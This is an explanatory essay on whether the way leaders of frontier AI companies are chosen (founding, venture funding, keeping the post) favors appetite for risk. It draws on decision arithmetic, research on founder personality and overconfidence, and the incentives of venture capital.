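# Does the way leaders of frontier AI companies are selected favor appetite for risk?

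## What the question means and who leads the frontier AI companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Only a handful exist, and in each of them a chief executive and a few colleagues decide how fast to build, how long to test and when to release. Some of the people who do this work think it could end in catastrophe, meaning mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Nearly everyone who would be harmed has no part in these decisions and is not paid for bearing the risk, so the harm is external, like the harm factory smoke does to neighbors.

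So it matters what kind of person ends up in charge. The leader of a frontier developer has usually started a company, persuaded investors to fund it, kept the top job, and chosen to build a technology that many of its builders call dangerous. Any of these steps might favor people who accept more risk than most people would. It is also possible that none of them does, and that the leaders behave as they do for other reasons.

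Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios pointed out that almost nobody would tolerate a risk like that from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, though inside a lab the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A chief executive who hears "10%" and carries on may like risk, but may also think the true figure is far lower, stand to gain a great deal, or believe that a worse company would build the technology instead.

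### When a person goes ahead

"Appetite for risk", or risk tolerance, here means how large a chance of loss a person accepts for a given gain when they know the chance. Perceived risk is the probability of harm that the person believes in, rightly or wrongly. Suppose one in fifty people who climb a mountain die on it. A climber who knows this and sets off anyway has a high risk tolerance, but one who thinks the figure is one in ten thousand may have a low risk tolerance and be underestimating the danger.

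A small piece of arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let *p* be the perceived risk of catastrophe, *B* the gain if no catastrophe comes, and *L* the loss if one does, both as the person deciding counts them. Weighted by probability, going ahead brings (1 − *p*)*B* and costs *pL*, so the person goes ahead if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the acceptance threshold: the highest probability of catastrophe at which this person would still go ahead.

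If *B* is 1, a person who counts the loss as 99 has a threshold of 1% and stops when the risk is higher. A person who counts the loss as 9 has a threshold of 10%. If both believe the risk is 5%, each expects a gain of 0.95, but the first expects a loss of 4.95 and the second a loss of 0.45. The first therefore stops and the second continues, even though they agree on every fact. New research on the danger would change one of their decisions only if it moved *p* below 1% or above 10%.

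It is tempting to read the threshold straight off what people do. This doesn't work, because quite different people end up doing the same thing:

| Who decides | *p* | *B* | *L* | Threshold | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious person | 5% | 1 | 99 | 1% | stops |
| Optimist, who sees less danger | 0.5% | 1 | 99 | 1% | goes ahead |
| Person with six times as much to gain | 5% | 6 | 99 | 5.7% | goes ahead |
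| Person who counts strangers' losses at a tenth | 5% | 1 | 13.5 | 6.9% | goes ahead |
| Person who likes risk | 5% | 1 | 9 | 10% | goes ahead |

The optimist has the same threshold as the cautious person and differs only in belief. For the person who discounts strangers, the loss of 99 consists of 4 to themselves and their family and 95 to everybody else. They count the 95 as only 9.5, which brings the total to 13.5. This person would refuse the same odds if the whole loss were their own, so the problem is indifference to others, not a taste for gambling. Only the person in the last row likes risk in the strict sense. They treat a loss 99 times the size of the gain as if it were 9 times the size, whoever bears it.

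From outside, all four who go ahead look reckless.

Part of *B* is private, and for founders that part can be enormous. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng overtakes Amodei and Brockman as AI's richest founder*, reported that Bloomberg's index put the fortune of Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at $36 billion. But a person who expects AI to cure most diseases also has a large *B*, because they count the benefits to everyone. Both kinds of gain raise the threshold by the same formula.

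The rule so far compares going ahead with a world in which nothing happens. Not every leader sees the choice that way. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarized a book by the journalist Kevin Roose on three of them, and described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a man who believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must get there before reckless rivals do. To allow for that, let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if the person stays out. Staying out now costs *qL*, and the threshold becomes

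(*B* + *qL*)/(*B* + *L*).

When *q* is zero, this is the old formula. Suppose the cautious person, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, believes that rivals would bring about a 4.5% risk anyway. Their threshold rises from 1% to about 5.5%, so they go ahead at a perceived risk of 5%, with no change in temperament, pay or concern for others. Whether that is a good decision depends on whether their estimate of *q* is right, and each company can believe that the others would create the risk anyway.

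### Three ways to be overconfident

The optimist's low *p* may be correct. If it is wrong because the optimist overestimates their own ability or judgment, the error is overconfidence. That is a mistake about facts, and we can't infer from it whether the person likes risk.

Psychologists had long used the word "overconfidence" loosely. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research into three errors and illustrated them with a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks she got five questions right when she got three has overestimated her score, and one who believes she came top when half the class did better has overplaced herself. The third error, overprecision, is being too sure of what one knows. Researchers typically test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. The ranges people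 give contain the right answer less than half the time.

For someone who runs an AI company, overestimation would be believing "we can keep this system under control" when the company can't, which lowers *p*. Overplacement would be believing "we are safer hands than our rivals", which makes *p* look small next to *q*. Overprecision doesn't affect a single decision under the rule above, because only the average estimate counts. A person who says "5%, and I'm certain" acts just like one who says "5%, but it could be 1% or 20%". Over time, though, the certain person sees little reason to wait for more evidence and revises the estimate too little when it arrives.

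These errors do not reliably occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did better than others. They suggest that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone scores 2. A student who vaguely senses that it went badly might guess that she scored 3. She knows less about how the rest of the class did, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 4. She has overestimated her own score but still believes she did worse than average.

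If keeping a very capable AI system under control is hard, as seems likely, this theory gives some reason to expect leaders to overestimate their chances of managing it. It gives no reason to expect them to think themselves better than their rivals; if anything, they should think themselves worse. But running a company is very different from taking a quiz, after which students learn their scores. Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimate small risks, such as being injured in a terrorist attack, so a leader's *p* could be too high as well as too low.

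### Selection and incentives

Leaders of AI companies might take more risk than other people would for two broad reasons. A selection effect comes from who gets the job, while an incentive effect comes from what the job rewards, whoever holds it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the job to a sensible manager chosen at random. If the manager soon takes the same risks, the incentives explain the risk-taking, but if the company slows down, the previous leader's character or beliefs mattered.

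In VandeHei's summary, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is a scientist who has to sprint in a race he did not want, which would be an incentive effect. Sam Altman of OpenAI comes across as someone who wants the biggest and fastest version of everything, almost regardless of the consequences, which sounds more like a trait he brought to the job. These portraits are one journalist's summary of another journalist's book, so they are useful as illustrations but weak evidence about anyone's motives.

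Selection can favor risk-takers even if nobody prefers them. Suppose 100 cautious founders each end up with a company worth 10, while of 100 bold founders, 95 end up with nothing and five with companies worth 100. The bold founders do worse on average, 5 against 10, but they run all five of the largest companies, so an observer who looks only at those companies will see no cautious founders.

Small biases at successive steps of selection can also compound. If bold people were 1.5 times as likely as cautious people to get through each of four steps (founding, funding, keeping the job, choosing to build), an even mix at the start would become about five bold people for every cautious one at the end (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). One step that favored caution could undo much of this effect. These figures are invented, and the real ratio at any step might be 1 or less.

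The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If incentives cause the risk-taking, replacing the chief executive does little, because the successor faces the same rewards. Changing those rewards has little effect on a leader who would take the risk without them. If the cause is a mistaken *p*, better evidence may be enough, provided the leader is willing to look at it.

### The leaders in December 2026

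The leader is easy to name for most of the companies, but two cases are less clear. *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026), for example, identified Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on December 1.

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers, according to Quartz. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. By May, every co-founder except Musk had left and a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, was running the unit, according to *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026). The unit took the name SpaceXAI in July, and Musk has since said that it will become SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). Musk remains chief executive of SpaceX, so he outranks whoever runs the unit.

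Meta also has two relevant leaders, its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. Wang still held that post in late November, when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, wrote about Wang's warning that humanity may lose control. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, traced Meta's AI laboratory to a phone call between the two men and reported that the company's finance chief had warned that failure would be very bad financially. Zuckerberg went ahead anyway, which is some sign of a tolerance for business risk. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, where most of what is at stake belongs to other people.

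| Company | Leader | Route to the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Co-founder (2015); took the post in 2019 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founder (2021) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Co-founder of DeepMind (2010), which Google bought in 2014 |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX; Michael Nicolls, head of the division as of May 2026 | Musk: founder of SpaceX and of xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026. Nicolls: appointed |
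| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Zuckerberg: co-founder (2004). Wang: appointed in 2025, after co-founding the data company Scale AI |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder (2023) |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | Founder (2023) |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch, chief executive from the company's start | Co-founder (2023) |

Nine of these ten people founded or co-founded a technology company, and seven of the eight companies have a founder at the very top. The exception is Google, where Hassabis answers to the parent company, whose founders made Sundar Pichai Google's chief executive in 2015. Pichai is a professional CEO, meaning someone appointed to run a company that others started. How easily these leaders could be removed varies a good deal. Liang, for example, kept firm control of DeepSeek when outside investors came in, according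 to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

Apart from having founded their companies, these leaders differ in many ways. Liang ran a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's launch (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). Yang graduated from Carnegie Mellon University only in 2019 (Combs, 2026, *Who is Zhilin Yang?*). Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Altman came to OpenAI from investing in startups. They work under American, British, Chinese and French law, and some of them distrust one another.

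A group this small can't settle the question. Suppose the most senior leader at each of the eight companies took a good test of risk tolerance, and six scored above the median for the general population. If eight people were drawn at random, six or more would score above the median about 14% of the time. The group also includes almost no non-founders to compare with the founders, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether founding, funding or the job itself had produced it. Useful evidence has to come from much larger groups, beginning with the many thousands of people who start companies of any kind.

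## Who starts companies: the personality and risk preferences of founders

Founders have a reputation as risk-takers, and a standard economic theory fits it. In Kihlstrom and Laffont's 1979 model, people differ only in how much they dislike risk. Those who dislike it least start firms, and everyone else works for them at a steady wage. If the model is right, the first step toward leading an AI company already favors an appetite for risk.

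Psychologists and economists have tested this prediction for decades and still disagree, partly because a person's attitude to risk is hard to measure.

### Measuring risk preference

The cheapest way to measure people's appetite for risk is to ask them about it. Some surveys have people rate their own willingness to take risks on a scale, and others present a hypothetical choice. In one long-running American survey, people imagine that they have a job with a guaranteed income for life, and say whether they would swap it for a job with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third.

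People may not know themselves well, though, and founders may like to think of themselves as bold, so some researchers offer lotteries with real money. A common version has ten rows, each with a choice between a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in both options rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the risky option in the fifth row, where it pays about $1.98 on average, compared with $1.80 for the safe one. People who switch later dislike risk more.

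Researchers can also judge people's appetite for risk by what they have done with their money or career rather than by what they say, such as whether they own shares or whether their first job was in an industry where earnings vary a lot.

These methods agree only weakly. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, tried two of them on 999 people who worked at CIC, a chain of shared offices in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis. The participants rated their own appetite for risk out of ten. As a reward for completing the survey, they then chose between a certain $5 gift card and a ticket in a draw for a $2,000 one. Of those who rated themselves 8 or higher, 71% took the ticket, against 59% of the rest. That difference is statistically reliable but small. If we treat both answers as yes or no, the correlation between them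 is at most about 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The draw may also measure a fondness for long shots more than a willingness to risk a career. A ticket was worth $2 on average, so a person indifferent to risk should have taken the $5, but most people in both groups took the ticket.

Noisy measures tend to hide real relationships. *Attitudes Toward Risk and Self-Employment of Young Workers* (Ahn, 2010) used the question about swapping jobs and estimated that people one standard deviation above the average in risk tolerance were 13% more likely to become self-employed. Without a correction for measurement error, the estimate would have been about 90% too low. A study that finds no difference in risk tolerance between founders and other people may therefore have measured it too imprecisely to detect one.

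### Are founders bolder than managers?

For AI companies, the most useful comparison is between founders and managers, because a company not led by a founder would most likely be led by a professional CEO.

In *Risk Propensity Differences Between Entrepreneurs and Managers*, a meta-analysis of existing comparisons, Stewart and Roth (2001) found that entrepreneurs were more prone to risk than managers. The difference was larger for entrepreneurs who wanted their companies to grow than for those who mainly wanted a family income. In *Risk propensity differences between managers and entrepreneurs*, Miner and Raju (2004) argued that the question was still unsettled and added 14 studies that used projective tests. In these tests, people respond to something ambiguous, for example by finishing a sentence, and a scorer infers their attitudes from the response. Entrepreneurs appeared more risk-averse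 than managers on these tests, and including the new data made the overall difference much weaker. Stewart and Roth (2004) replied in *Data quality affects meta-analytic conclusions* that methodological problems with the added data had distorted the result.

More pooling could not resolve this, since the two sides used different instruments. Giving the same people different kinds of test helps more. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2016) did this in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* with 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. The entrepreneurs rated themselves as more willing to take risks than the other two groups did. In the paid lotteries, however, they stood out for lower loss aversion and not for their risk aversion. Compared with a gain of the same size, a loss bothered them less than it bothered other people, which means they put a smaller number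 on *L* in the rule for going ahead.

At CIC, founders scored 22% to 41% higher than ordinary employees on three measures of risk tolerance (two self-ratings and the draw). Chief executives and other leaders who had not founded a company scored 13% to 24% higher than ordinary employees, and employees who had filed a patent scored 5% to 16% higher. The groups ranked in the same order on all three measures. But the gap between founders and the other leaders was narrowest on the draw, the only measure with a real reward. Kerr and colleagues suggest that founders may exaggerate their boldness because founders are stereotyped as bold. They also point out that building a startup could itself make a person more tolerant of risk, which would produce the same gap without any selection.

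Zhao, Seibert and Lumpkin (2010), in *The Relationship of Personality to Entrepreneurial Intentions and Performance*, pooled 60 studies. People with a taste for risk were more likely to intend to start a business, but risk-taking had no relation to how well businesses did. Intending to start a business is different from starting one, and much of this literature is about people who have never founded anything. Salmony and Kanbach (2021), in *Personality trait differences across types of entrepreneurs*, reviewed 95 papers and found that 17% of the studies sampled students in general with an interest in business, and 13% sampled business students. Others sampled Taiwanese farmers or shopkeepers in a Vietnamese market. Only about 2% sampled founders of technology companies.

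This mixture probably explains some of the contradictions. In *The Myth of the Risk-Tolerant Entrepreneur*, Xu and Ruef (2004) studied a representative sample of Americans who were starting a business and found them more risk-averse than other people. Xu and Ruef think many of them start businesses for independence and a sense of identity, and put up with the risk. Most new businesses are small and their owners want to keep them that way, so a representative sample consists mostly of people quite unlike someone raising billions of dollars for data centers. Stewart and Roth's growth-seekers and the founders at CIC are more like the leaders of AI companies, but still not very similar to them.

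Ambitious founders probably tolerate somewhat more risk than employees do. The difference between founders and managers is smaller and may lie largely in how founders describe themselves, so a single number for both comparisons would be misleading.

The size of this first filter is easier to judge from behavior. Hvide and Panos (2014), in *Risk Tolerance and Entrepreneurship*, followed 400,000 Norwegian men with full-time jobs, about 6,300 of whom later started a company. Those who owned shares were about 50% more likely to start one, which happens to match the ratio of 1.5 in the invented example of compounding steps. However, shareholders differ from others in more than their attitude to risk.

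### Misjudging the odds

People may start companies simply because they expect them to work. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro and colleagues, 2014) reports that over half of startups have stopped operating after six years and that three-quarters of entrepreneurs leave with no equity. Few founders expect this. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put it at 10 in 10. Only 39% gave other businesses like their own at least a 7 in 10 chance.

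These owners had already committed themselves, and people tend to exaggerate the merits of a choice they have made. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports an experiment that avoids this problem and separates overconfidence from a taste for risk. Students in groups decided simultaneously, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. If there was room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, every other entrant lost $10, and those who stayed out neither won nor lost. Nine entrants would therefore break even as a group, and ten or more would lose money.

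Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and the students' quiz scores decided it in others. The payoffs were identical, so liking risk gave students no reason to enter one kind of round more often than the other, but more of them entered when the ranking depended on skill. The effect was strongest among students who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their pay. They seem to have overlooked that everyone else in their session had volunteered for the same reason. A founder who enters the AI race because of an unusual talent for it is competing with other people who did the same.

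Founders select themselves, which can make them more optimistic than the wider group of people who consider starting a company. Suppose the true chance of failure is 60%, and a hundred people considering it make guesses that average 60% but range from 30% to 90%. If only those who guess below 50% go ahead, every founder is too optimistic, even though the hundred people had no bias as a group. This could reconcile founders' optimism with Moore and Healy's finding that people tend to underrate themselves against others on hard tasks, which surely include starting a company.

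*Trends in and contributions to entrepreneurship research* reports that Busenitz and Barney compared 124 entrepreneurs with 95 managers in large organizations and found the entrepreneurs more susceptible to biases in decision-making. Overconfidence was one of the two biases they examined. Another possibility is that founders simply like to compete. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) found that Chinese entrepreneurs were no keener than other people on plain gambles but were more willing to enter contests of skill, even when they did not overrate their own rank.

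Optimists do not always change course when they get better information. *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) studied Canadian inventors who had paid for an expert assessment of their ideas. The more optimistic inventors went on to spend more time and money even when the experts saw little prospect of success. Inventors who overestimated their own score on a knowledge test did not show this pattern.

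### What an uncertain fortune is worth

Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, asked how good a bet founding a company is. They used 20 years of data on founders backed by venture capital, which is money from funds that buy stakes in young companies. These founders take a below-market salary and hope for a payout when their company goes public or another company buys it. The average payout was $5.8 million, but almost three-quarters of founders got nothing, and a few got over a billion dollars.

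To value this bet, Hall and Woodward calculated its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum that a person would find equally attractive. That sum depends on how much the person dislikes risk, which economists often express as a coefficient of relative risk aversion. A person with a coefficient of two, a common assumption, would be indifferent to the job swap described earlier, with its even chance of doubling an income or losing a third of it. Hall and Woodward found that the founder's bet was worth only slightly more to such a person than a risk-free salaried job.

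A simplified version shows how an average of $5.8 million can shrink to so little. Let the founder have three chances in four of getting nothing and one in four of getting $23.2 million, which averages $5.8 million, and ignore the lost salary. With a coefficient of two, the satisfaction from wealth *w* is −1/*w*, so the certainty equivalent *x* solves

1/(*w* + *x*) = 0.75/*w* + 0.25/(*w* + $23.2 million).

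| Founder's wealth at the start | Sure sum worth as much as the bet |
| --- | --- |
| $300,000 | $98,000 |
| $1 million | $315,000 |
| $10 million | $2.1 million |
| $100 million | $4.9 million |

A larger prize would hardly help the founder with $300,000. Even an unlimited prize would be worth at most $100,000 to that founder, because there is a three-in-four chance of not getting it. A few years on a low salary could easily cost more than that.

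So people of modest means who found such companies are probably less risk-averse than the people in the table, or overrate their chances, or want something other than money. The calculation does not show which of these is true. Although everyone in the table has the same attitude to risk, the bet is worth fifty times as much to the richest as to the poorest. Musk was already very rich when he founded xAI, and Liang had a hedge fund before he founded DeepSeek. Starting an AI company was a modest financial risk for them, so it is weak evidence that they enjoy taking risks.

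### Which founders last

Risk tolerance seems to help people start companies more than it helps them run them. In the Norwegian data, the companies of men who had owned shares had about 25% lower sales and a 15% lower return on assets than those of other founders. Hvide and Panos had expected this, reasoning that bold people will start a company with a mediocre idea while cautious people need a very good one. Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos (2010), in *The Impact of Risk Attitudes on Entrepreneurial Survival*, found that Germans with a medium tolerance for risk were the least likely to give up self-employment, with exit rates about 40% lower than those of people at either extreme. *Explaining Entrepreneurial Status and Success from Personality* cites a similar result by Niess and Biemann.

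That step favors moderation, at least in ordinary businesses. But bold founders can fail more often than cautious ones and still run the largest companies, as in the earlier example. Kerr and colleagues found a hint of this at CIC, where leaders of companies that had raised more than $250,000 in venture funding appeared more tolerant of risk, but they warn that the comparison leaves out companies that failed.

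Two large studies of technology startups used software to infer founders' personality traits from what they had written online. One of them, *The Impact of Founder Personalities on Startup Success* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), covered more than 21,000 startups. It counted a startup as successful if it had gone public, bought another company or been bought itself. Successful founders stood out for their adventurousness (a liking for variety and new things), high energy and low modesty. There was no single founder type, and larger teams with a mix of personalities did better.

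Freiberg and Matz (2023), in *Founder Personality and Entrepreneurial Outcomes*, examined each stage separately for 10,541 founder-startup pairs. Open and agreeable founders were more likely to raise a first round of money, which depends on investors' preferences as well as on the founder. After that, these two traits made no difference. Conscientious founders, who are orderly and careful, also did better at raising early money, but once funded, their startups were less likely to be sold or listed on a stock market. Founders who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, did worse at every stage.

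If these results hold, the founders who come to run large companies are on average calmer and less careful than those who drop out earlier. But neither study measured risk tolerance. A person who seldom feels anxious may see less danger or may mind it less, and measuring these traits does not show which. It is also uncertain whether the traits contribute to success, because success may change how founders write.

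Other studies also point to different traits. Founders at CIC scored higher on neuroticism than ordinary employees, whereas *Big Five personality traits in the workplace* (2023) found that entrepreneurs and managers scored lower than employees, with no significant difference between entrepreneurs and managers. Ciavarella and colleagues (2004) linked conscientiousness to companies that lasted eight years or more. *Exploring differences among serial, portfolio, and novice entrepreneurs* (2025) compared 326 owners of small businesses and found that those who had started several did not differ from first-timers in any of the five broad traits psychologists usually measure. At CIC, however, repeat founders reported more tolerance for risk than first-time founders, so a difference in risk attitudes may not show up in the broad traits.

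### Whose money and whose lives

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a founder's own money and career, and boldness there need not carry over to other parts of life. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Attitude Scale*, asked people how likely they were to take various risks involving money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, such as betting a day's income on a horse race, going without a seat belt or cheating on their taxes. People were not consistently bold or cautious across these areas. Much of the variation came from how risky or rewarding each activity seemed to them, and less from how they felt about the risks they perceived.

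A founder who would stake everything on a startup may therefore be careful about a pandemic or a runaway AI system. Someone who is cautious with their own savings may also be careless with other people's lives, like the person in the earlier table who counts strangers' losses at a tenth of their full weight.

Agreeableness, which covers trust, modesty and altruism, is the closest thing in this literature to a measure of concern for others. In *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Entrepreneurial Status*, Zhao and Seibert (2006) found that entrepreneurs scored slightly lower on it than managers. But on a typical item, people say whether they have a forgiving nature, which is very different from saying what risk of death they would impose on strangers.

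## Whom venture investors fund and what they ask for

Fewer than one in 400 new businesses ever raise venture capital. Founders who raise it have usually agreed with investors on how fast the company should grow. Investors could favor risk-taking at this step by choosing bolder founders (a selection effect) or by giving whichever founders they choose a reason to act boldly (an incentive effect).

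### How a venture fund makes money

A venture fund invests money from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. The partners of a venture firm use this money to buy shares in young companies. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) says a fund typically invests in 25 to 40 of them. The fund gets its money back when a company goes public or another company buys it. The partners usually charge 2% of the capital each year and keep 20% of any profit, but they bear no share of a loss.

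*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) gives figures from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 funding rounds. In 65% of them, investors got back less than they had put in, and in only 4% did they get back at least ten times as much. According to VC Beast, 0.4% of deals returned more than 50 times the investment. Venture capitalists reported better results in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016), a survey of 681 firms. They said that about a quarter of their investments lost money and almost 10% returned ten times the investment.

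Venture returns therefore depend heavily on a few big winners. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, used records from Horsley Bridge, an institution that had invested in hundreds of venture funds since 1985. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. The best funds lost money on more of their investments than good funds did, but their big winners returned almost 70 times the amount invested, compared with about 20 times in the good funds. This doesn't prove that riskier investing is better on average. Funds that take big risks tend to rank near the top or the bottom, and the worst funds in these records also lost money often.

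An investor writing in Fortune (2010) objected that many startups end up somewhere between failure and enormous success, and that a fund can do very well without owning the one company that returns 100 times the money invested. That is fair, but a fund still has much more to gain from one enormous success than from several modest ones.

### Forty companies and one founder

Suppose a company can follow either of two plans. Plan A has a 60% chance of returning three times the money invested and otherwise returns nothing, so it returns 1.8 times the money on average. Plan B has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the money and otherwise returns nothing, so it returns 2.5 times on average. A fund puts $1 million into each of 40 such companies, which succeed or fail independently of one another.

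If all 40 companies follow plan B, the fund has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of at least one success, and a single success brings in $50 million, more than the $40 million it invested. On average, the fund collects $100 million under plan B and $72 million under plan A. But each founder has only one company, and moving from plan A to plan B raises the founder's chance of ending up with nothing from 40% to 95%.

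We can express that difference in dollars with the method used earlier for the founder's bet. For example, a founder might have $1 million in savings, a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two, and a stake that would pay $3 million if plan A succeeds or $50 million if plan B does. To this founder, plan A is worth as much as a guaranteed $818,000, while plan B is worth about $52,000 despite its higher average payoff.

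The fund's preference for plan B so far requires no appetite for risk, because plan B returns more on average and 40 companies make it fairly safe. But the way the partners are paid also encourages risk. Suppose plan B had only a 3% chance of success. It would then return 1.5 times the money on average, so the fund would expect to collect $60 million, compared with $72 million under plan A. The partners' expected share of the profit would still be about $6.4 million under either plan, because they lose nothing in the 30% of cases where all 40 companies fail. They may still hesitate to choose plan B, since a firm that has lost an entire fund will struggle to raise another.

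The actual chance is much lower than 5%. At the 0.4% rate in the Correlation figures, a fund with 40 average investments has about a 15% chance of holding at least one that returns more than 50 times the money invested. Partners therefore have a reason to want every company in the fund to aim for enormous size.

Suppose plan B also has a 2% chance of doing $100 million of uncompensated harm to people outside the company. Their expected loss is $2 million per company, while switching from plan A to plan B gains the investors only $0.7 million. With everyone's losses included, plan B is worth $0.5 million and plan A $1.8 million. Neither the fund nor the founder has a financial reason to count the $2 million, so they can bargain over how to share the gain without mentioning it. Spreading the money over 40 companies reduces the fund's risk but doesn't protect outsiders. If all 40 follow plan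 B, the chance that at least one causes the harm is 55%.

An AI catastrophe would differ from this example because the investors would be among the victims. A pension fund with investments across the whole economy could lose nearly everything, so it has a financial reason to care about the risk. But it would still be considering only its own losses.

### How investors win over cautious founders

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) bases a theory of venture capital on this conflict between investors who can spread their risks and founders who can't.

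They were arguing against an older view, which economists developed from 1990 onward, that investors restrain founders. A founder who spends investors' money might be lazy, waste it on perks or gamble with it. Investors therefore pay founders mainly in shares, hand over money in stages of a year or two, sit on the board, and replace founders who aren't up to the job.

Recent practice fits this view less well. In one study from the mid-1990s, 40% of founder CEOs lost the post within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, about 15% replaced the founder within four years. Venture investors controlled 37% of startup boards after the first large funding round in 2002, but only 10% in 2017. The usual explanation is that investors have too much money for too few good founders. Broughman and Wansley think this is partly right, but that it doesn't explain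 why investors would compete by giving up control when they could pay more for their shares. They argue that a higher price leaves the founder with a larger stake and therefore more risk, which founders are less able than anyone else involved to spread.

The main example is a startup that needs $20 million from investors. It can follow a low-risk or a high-risk strategy, and there are four equally likely outcomes, depending on how well things go early and late in its life.

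| How things go | Value, low-risk | Value, high-risk | Left after investors take $20 million, low-risk | Left after investors take $20 million, high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly, then badly | $12 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Badly, then well | $25 million | $50 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Well, then badly | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Well, then well | $75 million | $150 million | $55 million | $130 million |

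The high-risk strategy is worth $50 million on average and the low-risk one $33 million. If investors hold the same kind of shares as the founder, a moderately cautious founder still picks the low-risk strategy, because it always pays something.

Investors rarely accept the same kind of shares as the founder, however. They buy preferred stock, which entitles them to get their money back before the founder gets anything, and in this example they also receive part of what remains. The last two columns show how this changes the founder's choice. The low-risk strategy was better for the founder only when things ended badly, and in those cases the founder now gets nothing under either strategy. In the other two cases, the high-risk strategy leaves the founder with more, even after the investors take their share. So after the investment, even a very cautious founder would choose the high-risk strategy.

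A timid founder might refuse the deal. The founder in the example receives $30 million on average, but the payout is so uncertain that it is worth only about $12.8 million to them. Investors therefore offer to buy $2 million of the founder's own shares at a fair price if the company does well early on. The average payout stays at $30 million, but the founder keeps the $2 million even if the company later collapses, which makes the deal worth about $2.5 million more to them.

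Broughman and Wansley describe two other favors: job security when the company struggles and a soft landing if it fails. A soft landing might be a buyer that takes on the staff, a new job, or money for the founder's next startup. Contracts seldom promise any of this, so founders rely on an investor's reputation. Venture capitalists who sue founders later make fewer investments and raise smaller funds, which suggests that founders and other investors pay attention to reputation.

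### Cases, and what they can prove

Investors advise founders in private, so Broughman and Wansley rely on public statements and well-known cases. Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder turned venture capitalist, tells founders to launch products that embarrass them and to leave problems alone until they threaten the company's survival. The chief executive of Zenefits, an insurance startup, recalled that when he planned to hire 20 salespeople, an investor on the board told him to aim for five times as many. The company later let people without licenses sell insurance. Uber defied local taxi rules and lost billions of dollars on cheap rides, and its early investor Benchmark made $5.8 billion.

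Investors can be very tolerant of the founders they back. Adam Neumann took at least $700 million out of the office company WeWork, through share sales and loans, before its attempt to go public failed. The venture firms that backed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, took no board seats, and the exchange stole billions from its customers.

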